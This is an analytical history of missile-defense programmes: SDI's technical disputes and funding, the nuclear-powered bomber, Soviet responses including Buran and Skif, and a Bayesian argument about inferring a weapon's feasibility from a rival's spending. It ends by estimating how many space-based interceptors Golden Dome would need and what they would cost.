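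Critics of the American Physical Society's study of directed energy weapons noted that every error they had found in it made defense look harder than it was. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the Society who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, compared the report's publication to the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. In *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*, published later that year, Canavan disputed ten technical points, and the study panel's cochairmen, Bloembergen and Patel, answered each one.

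The panel warned that the Soviets could counter the weapons by building missiles whose engines burned out low in the atmosphere, where particle beams and X-rays could not reach them. Wood and Canavan replied that the part of the missile carrying the warheads would still have to climb to about 90 miles before releasing them, because air drag at lower altitudes would expose the decoys. The beams could reach down to 70 miles, which left about 12 seconds to attack that part before it released the warheads.

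Twelve seconds might be enough for an X-ray laser, which fires at many targets at once. Whether it was enough for a particle beam depended on what counted as a kill. Wood and Canavan thought a pulse of a few thousandths of a second might scramble a missile's onboard computers. The panel agreed that disrupting electronics would take less energy than breaking the missile apart, but cautioned that the defender might not know whether it had worked. Structural damage might take ten seconds of continuous fire at a single target.

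Later progress supported the panel's caution about timing. GAO's June 1993 report *Ballistic Missile Defense* shows that the SDI office had planned in 1984 to spend $1,121 million on the space-based chemical laser and had allocated $873 million by fiscal 1993. The office still wanted two more years and $176 million. Lack of money probably caused some of the delay, but the project had received 78 percent of the planned sum and remained unfinished. The office requested only $103 million for all beam weapons in fiscal 1994. It had transferred the free-electron laser to the Army, which did not fund it that year.

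### The dispute over the X-ray laser

Teller claimed that one X-ray laser "the size of an executive desk" could shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Bloembergen and colleagues accepted that researchers had made an X-ray laser work, but they found no proof that it could become a useful weapon, and its physics still needed testing. By then researchers had also traced some of its early good results to instrument errors.

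Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside Livermore. Roy Woodruff directed the laboratory's nuclear weapons research until 1985, when he resigned in a dispute with its administrators. He told Time in late 1987 that most of the staff would not support what Teller had told Reagan. Several Livermore scientists suspected that Teller's optimism had led Reagan to start SDI. Teller's optimism may have encouraged him, but *They Called It Star Wars* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) traces Reagan's interest in missile defense to the 1960s, well before this laser existed.

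In 1985 congressional staff interviewed scientists and engineers working on the program at several defense laboratories, and Spinardi reports that most saw little progress toward a major breakthrough. Officials could therefore hear doubts from people whose jobs depended on the program, as well as from outside critics.

### Interceptors, software and a successful test

As work on beam weapons fell behind, the SDI office turned to interceptors that would destroy missiles by hitting them. According to Time, the 1987 plan called for about 1,000 orbiting platforms, each with five small rockets. The Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost at more than $60 billion.

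The interceptors needed no new physics, but their design assumed slow-burning Soviet missiles. Planners designed them to catch the SS-18, which took five minutes to burn its fuel and release its warheads, but the Soviets were already deploying missiles that burned for three minutes. An internal Livermore study estimated that the United States might need 100,000 interceptors in orbit by the mid-1990s to have a chance against newer missiles and countermeasures. Even against the SS-18, one Livermore analyst expected 50 to 70 percent of the missiles to get through. *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (Bateman, 2023) describes the orbiting platforms, or "garages," as easy targets for anti-satellite weapons.

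Whichever weapons SDI used, its software would have to track thousands of objects, assign targets and check the results within minutes. In 1985 David Parnas, a prominent software engineer, resigned from an SDI panel on computing and argued that nobody could ever trust such a program, however good its programmers were. He reasoned that large programs become reliable through use, as engineers find and correct errors under real conditions. Missile defense software would have to work the first time, against weapons and tactics its designers could only guess at, in a battle too short for repairs. Simulations could test only the situations people had thought of.

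The panel that Parnas had left replied in December 1985 that the problem was manageable if designers divided the system into parts that could fight with little coordination. An error in one part would then be less likely to disable the rest. This addressed the danger of a central failure but not Parnas's point about testing, because thousands of interceptors running the same program could all make the same mistake. In 1988 OTA saw a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle.

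The Army's Homing Overlay Experiment gave the program one clear success in June 1984, when its fourth interceptor used an infrared sensor to find and hit a dummy warhead in space. In 1993 former officials alleged in the press that the Army had rigged the test. Congressional auditors reported in 1994 that the Pentagon had planned to deceive the Soviets by putting explosives in the target so that a near miss would look like a hit. But the early interceptors missed by too much for the Pentagon to use the explosives, and it dropped the plan before the fourth flight.

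The auditors concluded that the interceptor had guided itself to the target. They also found that testers had heated the target and flown it side-on to make it easier for the infrared sensor to detect, and that the Pentagon had not told Congress this. The test was therefore good evidence that one object could hit another at great speed under favorable conditions, but it could not show how a defense would cope with decoys or thousands of warheads. A smaller interceptor based on the same approach hit its target in 1991 and failed in a second test in 1992.

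### What Congress paid

Congress gave the program less than presidents requested every year from fiscal 1985 to 1991. The shortfall averaged 31 percent, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program*, a statement to Congress on behalf of GAO (Conahan, 1991). It was 21 percent in 1985 and 36 percent in both 1990 and 1991.

The table gives requests and funding for selected years and for the period as a whole. The figures for 1985 and 1986 draw on two Los Angeles Times articles, *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation* and *Panel Votes $2.5 Billion for 'Star Wars' Research*. Those for 1988 come from Time, and the 1990 request comes from the Heritage Foundation's *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto*. The 1985 request and the 1990 appropriation are estimates based on Conahan's percentages.

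| Fiscal year | Requested, $ billions | Provided, $ billions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | about 1.8 | almost 1.4 | 21% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.75 (authorized) | 26% |
| 1988 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 33% |
| 1990 | 5.6 | about 3.6 | 36% |
| 1985–1993 | over 40 | about 30 | almost 30% |

The 1990 request was Reagan's last. President Bush cut it by $1 billion before Congress acted, so part of that year's reduction came from the White House. The 1988 request included about $600 million for the Department of Energy, according to the Congressional Budget Office (1987).

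These percentages can make Congress look stricter than it was. The Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of the Costs of the Administration's Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985-1989* (1984) put funding at $991 million in 1984 and planned funding at $3.79 billion in 1986. Congress authorized $2.75 billion for 1986, which was well below the plan but almost three times the 1984 level.

The Physical Society's report came out while Congress was considering the 1988 budget. Cirincione (2024), in *The Long, Sad History of Weapons in Space*, argues that the report and the hearings on it largely ended the belief that the United States could soon deploy giant lasers in space. Cirincione is a strong critic of the program and later led a House committee's investigations of missile defense. Congress cut the budget request by a third in November, but the program still received an increase, since Time's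 total for the program implies a 1987 appropriation of a little over $3 billion.

Congress cut the budget partly because of technical doubts, but also because it was trying to reduce the federal deficit and disagreed with the administration over policy. Large cuts had begun before the physicists reported. Officials blamed Congress for the delays, and the White House science adviser, William Graham, said that "the real problems now are not technical". Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary for most of this period, later claimed that adequate funding would have allowed the administration to deploy a first phase by 1993.

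The cuts fell heavily on beam weapons, which reviewers doubted most. These weapons accounted for nearly half of the gap between the request and the appropriation for 1987. But the SDI office kept planning for its full request and then shrinking projects when the money did not arrive. Conahan reported that the office cancelled STARLAB, an experiment in tracking targets and pointing beams, after spending $600 million. It also reduced the free-electron laser to basic research after building a $72.4 million test facility. Budget pressure therefore ended some experiments that could have answered the physicists' questions.

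Abrahamson and Cooper, two former SDI directors, argued in 1993 that the Pentagon would have spent about $30 billion on the same technologies even without SDI. When the SDI office opened, it took over existing projects, and only $50 million of its first-year money was for new work. The two men had an interest in making the program look inexpensive, and plans made before 1983 might not have survived later budget cuts. Still, ending SDI would not necessarily have ended the research.

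### How the goal moved

Reagan described the goal in different ways. In 1985 he told visitors that SDI might soon protect the country "just as a roof protects us from the rain", but he later wrote that he had never thought of it as an impenetrable shield. Most of his officials avoided promising a near-perfect defense. Abrahamson presented SDI as an addition to nuclear deterrence, not a replacement for it.

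Inside the administration, Paul Nitze proposed three conditions for deployment. A defense had to be militarily effective, able to survive an attack on itself, and cheaper to expand than to overcome. Reagan adopted these conditions in May 1985. They seemed to rule out deployment for the foreseeable future, but they did not stop research, because a weapon that failed them could still be worth studying.

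In early 1987 Weinberger began promoting a first system called Phase 1, which would combine space-based and ground-based interceptors. It was meant to preserve enough American nuclear forces to retaliate, and planners assumed that it would stop about 30 percent of a Soviet attack. The Pentagon's acquisition board approved the plan for further development in July, three months after the Physical Society's council had warned against early commitment. The council's broader worry about deploying immature technology applied to Phase 1, although the physicists' findings about beams did not directly apply because the system relied on interceptors. Later that year Abrahamson admitted that research did not yet show whether a major deployment was justified.

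Wood and Teller proposed Brilliant Pebbles to solve the problems of cost and vulnerability. It would replace the orbiting garages with thousands of small interceptors, each with its own sensors and computer, and an attacker would have to destroy them one by one. In February 1989 Abrahamson predicted that the SDI office could prove the technology in two years and deploy it three years later, as part of a system costing no more than about $25 billion. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney approved the new emphasis the next month.

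The official cost estimate for Phase 1 fell from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in 1989, after the program switched to Brilliant Pebbles interceptors. The saving was only a projection, since nobody had yet built the interceptors in quantity. The president planned to decide on deployment in 1993, and Conahan noted that the schedule left no time to test the parts together before then. The administration later postponed the decision. Three tests of Brilliant Pebbles between 1990 and 1992 all failed to some degree.

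In January 1991 Bush announced a less ambitious system, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, meant to stop up to about 100 missiles launched by accident, by a small nuclear power or by terrorists. The SDI office estimated its cost at $41 billion in 1988 dollars. Spinardi writes that even the Pentagon and the CIA seemed skeptical of these threats. But Iraqi missile attacks in the Gulf War that winter made the danger seem more immediate, and the Patriot's apparent success made defense look possible. In 1991 Congress passed a Missile Defense Act that favored ground-based interceptors and took Brilliant Pebbles out of the deployment plan, partly because the ABM Treaty banned space-based defenses.

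The Clinton administration ended Brilliant Pebbles in 1993. That May, Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced the end of the "Star Wars" era and renamed the SDI office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. Its first priority became protecting troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, and its second was defending the United States. The administration requested $3.8 billion for fiscal 1994, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (July 1993).

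### Technical evidence or the end of the Cold War?

Technical evidence best explains the changes before 1989. Officials gave up on a near-perfect shield while the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads and was building better missiles. They also moved from beams to interceptors after the beams had fallen far short of the power a weapon would need. The Physical Society's report cannot have caused the whole shift, because Weinberger was promoting Phase 1 before the report came out. But the office had received the report for security review the previous autumn, and the program's scientists knew the results of their own experiments.

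The end of the Cold War explains more of the change in 1991 than technical criticism does. As the risk of a massive Soviet attack faded, the program needed a different purpose. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because the new goal of stopping 100 missiles was also much easier technically than stopping a full Soviet attack. Brilliant Pebbles did badly in tests, but better results might not have saved it, because it also conflicted with a treaty and many in Congress did not want to endanger new arms reductions.

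SDI's budget changed less than its goal. Congress provided $3.9 billion in 1988 and about $3.6 billion in 1990, and the Clinton administration requested $3.8 billion for 1994. After inflation, the 1994 request was worth less than the 1988 funding, and Clinton cut the spending that Bush had planned for 1994 to 1999 by about half. Missile defense still kept most of its funding after the Soviet Union collapsed. By the two-budget-year test, SDI continued after the 1987 report, with slightly more money at first and then roughly level funding. The reviews influenced which weapons Congress funded much more than whether it kept funding the program.

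## Does a rival's spending show that a weapon will work?

Supporters of space weapons could point to the Soviet Union as well as to American experiments. During Jimmy Carter's presidency, George Keegan, a former head of Air Force intelligence, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in beam weapons. Cirincione writes that such claims became the main argument for putting American weapons in space.

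When governments assessed the nuclear-powered bomber, the space shuttle and SDI, they assumed that a rival would not pay for a weapon that could not work. That assumption is sound if the rival has learned something from tests that the other side has not run, but not if the rival is spending mainly because the other side is. Historians can now compare the governments' guesses with what their rivals knew.

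### Why a reactor was too heavy for a bomber

In May 1946 the Air Force hired the Fairchild company to study whether a nuclear reactor could drive an airplane. Such a plane would not have to turn back for fuel. The Air Force later asked for a bomber that could leave a base deep inside the United States, take a roundabout route to any target in the world and return. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* describes the two competing engines.

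An ordinary jet engine burns fuel to heat compressed air. General Electric's "direct cycle" engine instead forced the air through the reactor, where hot fuel elements heated it before it drove the turbine and left through the exhaust. In Pratt & Whitney's "indirect cycle," liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to a second loop of liquid metal, which heated the air through radiators inside the engine.

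Both designs had to shield the crew from the reactor's neutrons and gamma rays, which only a thick mass of material can stop. A submarine can carry such a shield easily, but an airplane has to lift it. General Electric's reactor had to be big to have enough hot surface to heat the air, and the shield around it had to be bigger still. The extra weight required more thrust, and therefore a more powerful or hotter reactor. General Electric expected about 26,000 pounds of thrust with air entering the turbine at 1,500°F and about 42,000 at 1,700°F, but the hotter version needed fuel elements that engineers had not finished developing.

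Liquid metal carries heat better than air, so Pratt & Whitney's reactor could be smaller and its shield lighter. But nobody had used its coolant in a reactor before, its structural alloy was still experimental, and the company had never built a reactor. Designers could also save weight by putting part of the shield around the reactor and part around the crew. That left the rest of the airplane exposed to radiation, so engineers had to find out how well tires, oils and insulation would withstand it.

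The ground tests went well. In January 1956, at a government test station in Idaho, a reactor supplied all the heat to run a jet engine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion* puts that reactor's output at 20 megawatts. By January 1961, a later reactor had started two jet engines and brought them to normal operation on nuclear power alone. But the laboratory also reports that one of the program's reactors gave off more gamma radiation than expected, which might have required an even heavier shield.

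The flight tests covered only the shield. Between July 1955 and March 1957 the Air Force made 47 flights with modified B-36 bombers, which carried a small working reactor but flew on conventional engines. No American aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Air Force's partner in the program, would not allow test flights from its Idaho station. A government committee had advised holding them over the ocean because a crash could release radioactive material.

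### Fifteen years of doubtful reviews

Officials heard early that the nuclear-powered airplane would disappoint. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson cancelled the first planned nuclear test flights in 1953, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *History in Two*. He thought that even if everything had gone perfectly, the result would have been "a bum airplane," a remark that heads a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024).

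The program soon recovered. In 1955 the Air Force issued a requirement for a nuclear bomber that could dash to its target at supersonic speed and enter service in 1963. Detailed design work showed that the plane would be too heavy and its dash too short, and the Eisenhower administration cancelled it in December 1956, but work on the engines continued. Two Air Force panels concluded in 1957 that nobody could meet the requirement with existing technology, and a Pentagon panel agreed in February 1958.

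In July 1959, Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, wrote that after spending about $900 million, the nuclear aircraft program was still at least four years from flying with an engine that "can just barely fly." He blamed a long search for short cuts to an early flight, which had left little money for developing a better reactor. York did not think nuclear flight was impossible, and he recommended more work on advanced reactors, but he expected nothing of military use before about 1970.

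President Kennedy ended the program on March 28, 1961. It had cost $1.04 billion, split almost evenly between the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission. Kennedy told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect and that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. Some research on reactors and heat-resistant materials continued as a civilian project. By the two-budget-year test, the program continued after the 1957 findings but ended after York's review. It ended partly because of that review and partly because long-range missiles could by then do the bomber's job.

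### The Soviet bomber that wasn't nuclear

In late November 1958 the Pentagon finished a budget review in which it refused to pay for test flights of a nuclear-powered aircraft. On December 1 the trade magazine Aviation Week (1958) reported that the Soviets were already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The magazine gave the plane's dimensions and engine details and said observers had seen it flying near Moscow.

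Some Defense Department officials thought there might be some truth in the report of a Soviet atom-powered bomber, according to *Atom-Powered Bomber*, a wire story in Papers Past. Time's *Armed Forces Slow Bird* reported that others at the Pentagon were skeptical. Senator Dennis Chavez, who chaired the subcommittee on military appropriations, promptly offered President Eisenhower all the money he wanted for an American version. Eisenhower told reporters on December 10 that no reliable evidence supported the report.

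The plane was a conventional bomber, known in the West as the Bounder, and it did not fly until October 1959. Garthoff (2016) concludes in *Swallow and Caspian Sea* that most of the article was invented to win support for the American program. The magazine's editor later argued that whether the aircraft had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point," because the United States was falling behind.

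But the Soviet Union did have a program, which the Americans had helped to start. Soviet scientists had studied nuclear-powered flight since 1952 without much official urgency. Soviet intelligence learned of an American flight to test reactor shielding in December 1955 and judged it a success. Over the next few years, Soviet engineers fitted a reactor into a Tu-95 bomber. They flew it in the summer of 1961 and found that shielding the crew was too difficult. As in the American test, the reactor did not propel the aircraft. The Soviet leadership cancelled the project soon afterwards, within months of Kennedy's decision.

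In November 1957 American intelligence agencies admitted that they had no positive evidence of Soviet research on nuclear aircraft, but they estimated that the Soviets were probably testing components. In 1958 the Air Force thought that a Soviet prototype might already be flying. General Electric studied an engine design in a Soviet book that year and found it realistic, but saw no sign that anyone was building it. Garthoff notes that the official estimates changed more with the fortunes of the American program than with new information about the Soviet one.

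The agencies were right that the Soviets were working on a nuclear airplane, but it was a mistake to treat this as a reason for confidence in the American one. In 1959 Garthoff, then with the CIA, interpreted for a visiting Soviet nuclear official and asked him privately about the program. The official said the Soviet Union had one because "it would be foolish not to."

### How much should a rival's budget count?

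Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a way to answer this. Suppose an official thinks a proposed weapon has a 10 percent chance of working, and a rival then starts to fund the same weapon. The official believes the rival would fund it 90 percent of the time if it works and 60 percent of the time if it does not, since governments often fund weapons that fail.

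Imagine 1,000 weapons like this one. About 100 of them would work, and the rival would fund 90 of those. The other 900 would fail, and the rival would fund 540 of them. Of the 630 weapons the rival funds, 90 would work:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 14 percent

So the rival's decision to fund the weapon raises the chance that it will work from 10 percent to about 14 percent. How much the chance rises depends on the ratio between the two funding rates, here 90 to 60. The next table keeps the 10 percent starting point and varies the funding rates. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

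| Kind of rival | Funds it if it works | Funds it if it doesn't | Chance it works if the rival funds it | Chance it works if the rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds many weapons that fail | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Copies almost everything | 95% | 93% | 10% | 7% |
| Funds only after good test results | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |

A careful rival's funding decision provides a lot of information about whether a weapon will work, but a rival that merely copies provides almost none, because it would have spent the money either way. The official therefore needs to know why the rival is paying, which a budget figure alone doesn't show. In the first row, learning that the rival examined the weapon and declined to fund it changes the estimate much more than learning that it went ahead.

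A rival may have secret results, which is a good reason to look for signs of successful tests. Such signs are much stronger evidence than spending. The Soviet ICBM test in August 1957, for example, showed directly that such a missile could fly. A government may also want to match a rival as a precaution, in case the weapon works and only the rival has it. The strength of that argument depends on how much is at stake, and it is about the same whether the weapon has a 10 percent or a 14 percent chance of working.

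### Buran and the hidden purpose

In the 1970s, NASA promoted the Space Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft, as a cheaper way to reach orbit. Soviet analysts could not see how it would repay its enormous cost, so they assumed that the Americans had a better reason for building it than the one they gave.

*Space system “Shuttle,” part of USA’s nuclear attack arsenal?* (Korhonen, 2013) describes an analysis by Mstislav Keldysh, the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which suggested that the Shuttle could drop huge nuclear bombs on Moscow with almost no warning. Korhonen finds no evidence that the United States ever seriously considered this, and attributes the Shuttle to domestic politics. Cathleen Lewis, a curator at the Smithsonian, told National Geographic that another Soviet theory was that the Shuttle would capture or destroy satellites.

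The analysts were right to doubt the Shuttle's economics, but they wrongly assumed that the American government would build something uneconomic only if it had a secret military plan for it. A poor decision would have explained the expense just as well.

The Soviet Union built its own shuttle, Buran, which flew once, without a crew, in 1988. Day's *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* cites the historian Bart Hendrickx, who found that the decision to build Buran came five weeks before the institute's study of March 1976. The study therefore cannot have caused the approval, though it might have put in writing a fear that officials already held. Many accounts still say that the bombing theory persuaded Soviet leaders to approve Buran. The Space Review reports that Boris Gubanov, the longtime chief designer of Buran and its Energiya rocket, wrote in his memoirs that a report from Keldysh had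 won over the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

The Soviets' general wish to keep up with the Americans is better documented. Lewis says that they felt they had to match American achievements in kind, and that many people in their own space program objected to the cost. Smithsonian Magazine's *White Elephant* finds no clear purpose for Buran beyond keeping pace. A report quoted in The Space Review says that Soviet engineers made heavy use of NASA documents, many of them unclassified, on the Shuttle's airframe, materials and computers.

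An American official who took Buran as proof that reusable spaceplanes made military sense would have been relying on a Soviet decision that copied an American one.

### How the Soviets answered SDI

Soviet experts had good reason to doubt SDI from the start, because their own country had tried something similar. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party official who dealt with the defense industry. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a large program, Terra-3, to develop lasers for missile defense, but closed it in 1978 after failing to show that the lasers could stop a warhead. Soon after Reagan's 1983 speech, a Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

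The Soviet Union still began to match SDI. The defense industry saw a chance to get money for its projects, and skeptics in the leadership had no alternative to offer. On July 15, 1985, the leadership approved two large research programs, D-20 for ground-based missile defenses and SK-1000 for space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The stated aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed to deploy a defense. Most of the projects had begun before SDI. SK-1000 even included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite program, probably because the industry thought the label would protect their funding.

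One of these older projects was Skif, a laser satellite meant to attack other satellites. Work began in 1976, but by 1984 its designers still had no laser suitable for use in space. The 1985 decisions required them to fly a spacecraft the following year anyway, even if it was only a mock-up. By the time the spacecraft was ready, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to persuade the United States to keep weapons tests out of space, so officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The new Energiya rocket performed well when it launched the spacecraft on May 15, 1987, but an error in the spacecraft's guidance software kept it from reaching orbit.

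In 1985 the industry had presented Skif as a way to preserve the strategic balance, but by 1987 Gorbachev's government saw it as an obstacle to arms control. This change, more than the failed launch, was why work on Skif had stopped by September.

The Soviets also found a cheaper response to SDI. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. Two days later the Soviet leadership asked for faster work on countermeasures. The resulting plans, approved the next summer, included engines that burned for less time, coatings to absorb a laser's heat, missiles that rotated so that a beam could not stay on one spot, and better decoys. Designers also studied replacing the single second stage of the large SS-18 missile with eight small ones, to give a defender many more targets early in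 the flight.

A companion program would attack the American satellites directly. The Soviets estimated that it would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The second figure exaggerates the difference, since SK-1000 included so much ordinary space work. The difference is still large, though, and most of the countermeasures used proven technology. The Soviets did not deploy the missile countermeasures, because they had planned them for use if arms control failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

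In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and the two countries signed that treaty in December. According to Bateman, pressure from SDI was not a significant factor in Gorbachev's decision. Gorbachev wanted to slow the arms race as part of his economic reforms, and his advisers had persuaded him that countermeasures would be effective and affordable. Some Soviet officials still worried about what SDI might lead to, and Moscow kept the same condition in the talks on long-range weapons until September 1989.

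### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union?

Many of Reagan's admirers believe that SDI helped to win the Cold War by drawing the Soviet Union into a technological race that it could not afford. If so, SDI would have been a good investment even if the weapon did not work.

Podvig finds no evidence that SDI, or the Soviet response to it, added substantially to a military burden that was already heavy. The most expensive programs the Soviets counted as part of their response, such as the Moscow missile defense and the Energiya rocket with Buran, were under way long before 1983. Most of the newer projects never got beyond paper studies, and those that did were among the cheapest. Soviet documents show little discussion of moving resources from military to civilian uses until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI.

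Podvig acknowledges that Soviet cost figures are too unreliable to measure the burden of the programs exactly, so he judged their scale mainly by the hardware the Soviets tested and deployed. A large hidden cost would be hard to reconcile with so little hardware, but a moderate one is possible.

The weaker claim that SDI played some role in the Soviet collapse is harder to dismiss. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that it did, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. SDI did alarm Soviet officials, some of whom feared that its research on sensors and software would widen the American lead in computing. That fear may have strengthened the case for economic reform. Podvig, however, thinks that SDI mostly helped Soviet hard-liners, who could use it to justify their own programs, and that it made arms control more difficult. There is strong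 evidence against the idea that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, but the evidence on whether it influenced Soviet thinking at all is much less decisive.

### How copying feeds a race

Two governments that watch each other's spending can both grow more confident that a weapon will work without learning anything new about it. Suppose the official in the earlier example treats each increase in the rival's budget as fresh evidence, as strong as the first. Over four increases, the official's estimate of the chance that the weapon works rises from 10 percent to 14, 20, 27 and then 36 percent. But if the rival is only responding to spending by the official's own government, the correct figure is still close to 10 percent.

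When Keegan warned of a Soviet lead in beam weapons, the Soviets had spent heavily on lasers, but they were closing or had already closed their main missile defense project because it had failed. American fears of Soviet beams helped to justify SDI, and SDI helped the Soviet defense industry win approval for new work on beams. Garthoff adds that American intelligence had long suspected one Soviet site of developing beam weapons, but when Americans could finally visit in 1992, they learned that its staff had been studying a nuclear-powered rocket for a trip to Mars.

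News that Terra-3 had failed would have been more useful to American planners than any estimate of its cost, but such news was hard to get. Governments sometimes show off new weapons or exaggerate them. In November 1961, after cancelling their nuclear airplane, Soviet military leaders proposed spreading a false story that it had flown successfully, though there is no sign that they did so. Failures usually attracted less attention. Podvig notes that Soviet officials rarely cancelled a program formally and instead let its money and political support run out until the work stopped.

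## Is Golden Dome repeating the Strategic Defense Initiative?

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a defense against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The design had to include large numbers of space-based interceptors that could hit missiles in the boost phase. The American Institute of Physics quotes the order as saying that Reagan's program "was canceled before its goal could be realized." That May, Trump said the system would cost $175 billion and take three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). He also promised that it would mean "forever ending" the missile threat (Moric, *Dome of Delusion*, 2025).

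Golden Dome has revived SDI's main idea, and its aims have already narrowed, as SDI's did. The biggest difference is that rockets and satellites are now much cheaper. This weakens the old cost objection to space-based interceptors, but most interceptors would still be out of range when a missile was launched.

### What has changed since the 1980s

Launching a kilogram into orbit cost about $25,000 during SDI. In early 2026 the rocket company SpaceX charged $74 million for a Falcon 9 launch, or about $4,200 a kilogram. Stein and colleagues cite a report that SpaceX's own cost may be as low as $857 a kilogram. SpaceX also has about 10,500 Starlink internet satellites in orbit, so a company can mass-produce satellites and operate thousands at once. But internet satellites have a simpler job, because they don't have to find and catch a missile within two minutes.

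Better sensors might let a defender fire sooner. Gregory Canavan, the Los Alamos physicist who had defended SDI's beam weapons, argued in 2003 that new satellites could cut the wait before firing at a solid-fueled missile to 30 seconds. The American Physical Society's 2025 study still assumes a wait of 45 seconds.

The missiles have improved too. North Korea has now deployed the solid-fueled Hwasong-18, which probably burns for only about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15. The legal position has also changed, because the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

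### How many interceptors does one missile require?

The absentee ratio depends mainly on how far an interceptor can fly before the missile's engines stop. In the American Physical Society study, an interceptor leaves its satellite 45 seconds after a Hwasong-18 launches and must hit the missile within 165 seconds of the launch, so it has 120 seconds to fly. It needs about 40 seconds to reach 4 kilometers per second, so it can cover about 400 kilometers, compared with 480 if it flew at that speed the whole time.

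The satellites' orbits take them over the whole area between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, about 360 million square kilometers. Dividing this by the area of the circle that one interceptor can reach gives a rough absentee ratio:

360,000,000 ÷ (π × 400²) ≈ 720

With 720 interceptors in orbit, an average of one would be within reach, but sometimes there would be two and sometimes none. The study estimates that the United States would need at least 1,600 to guarantee that at least one is always within reach.

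Small delays greatly increase the number of interceptors needed because the area each one can cover depends on the square of its reach. If commanders took 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, the reach would fall to about 280 kilometers, and the study's minimum would rise to 3,600 interceptors.

Ten missiles launched together would require ten times as many interceptors as one, or 16,000 if the system allowed no time for a decision and 36,000 if it allowed 30 seconds. A constellation sized for one missile would be enough if the launches were at least 200 seconds apart, because other satellites would have moved into place, but the attacker chooses the timing.

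These satellites would also have to fly so low that air drag would pull them down after about five years, so the defender would have to replace about a fifth of them every year. For a constellation of 16,000, that means 3,200 new interceptors a year, or 64,000 over 20 years.

The study also gives 1,600 as the number needed against four of the slower Hwasong-15s, so the figure is easy to misread. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*, for example, quotes it as the number for four Hwasong-15s.

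Stein and colleagues used similar geometry in their September 2026 model for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. They imagined a North Korean base with four missiles that burn for only 100 seconds. North Korea may not be able to build such a missile yet, but the physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile could burn this fast with only a 5 percent increase in weight. In the model, a defense against missiles from China's silo fields needs several thousand interceptors under the most favorable assumptions and tens of thousands under less favorable ones.

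The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives a third cost estimate, for a constellation of 7,800 interceptors. The table compares the three.

| Source | Attack | Seconds from launch to firing | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society | 1 Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 45 | at least 1,600 |
| American Physical Society | 10 Hwasong-18s | 45 | about 16,000 |
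| American Physical Society | 10 Hwasong-18s | 75 | about 36,000 |
| American Physical Society | 4 Hwasong-15s (liquid fuel) | 65 | about 1,600 |
| Stein and colleagues | 4 missiles with a 100-second burn | 30 | over 5,000 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 10 ICBMs | probably about 15 | 7,800 |

Different assumptions about how soon after a missile launch the interceptors fire could explain most of the difference between 16,000 and 7,800. The budget office did not publish its firing time, but Stein and colleagues infer from their own model that it was about 15 seconds. In the worked example, firing at 15 seconds instead of 45 would cut the ten-missile constellation from 16,000 to about 9,500. Firing that early would require a breakthrough in sensors, since a solid-fueled missile takes about 30 seconds to climb above the clouds. It would also leave people no time to decide whether to fire,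 so the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

### Can cheap satellites win the cost race?

Nitze's rule from the 1980s was that adding to a defense should cost less than adding to the attack. The American Physical Society study assumes that an interceptor and its share of the satellite carrying it weigh about 600 kilograms. The 1,600 interceptors needed for each additional Hwasong-18 would therefore weigh about 960 tonnes with their share of the satellites. They would cost between $31 billion and $52 billion at the prices in a 2012 National Academies report, or about $2.9 billion at the $3 million a tonne that Starlink expected to pay for satellites and launches combined.

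The study estimates that another ICBM would cost about $20 million, based on the American Minuteman. Even at Starlink's prices, the defender would have to spend roughly 145 times as much as the attacker. A rich country can sometimes afford to outspend a poor one, but on these figures it would have to spend $29 billion to counter ten more North Korean missiles costing $200 million. The study also found no case in which the Pentagon bought a whole space system at commercial prices.

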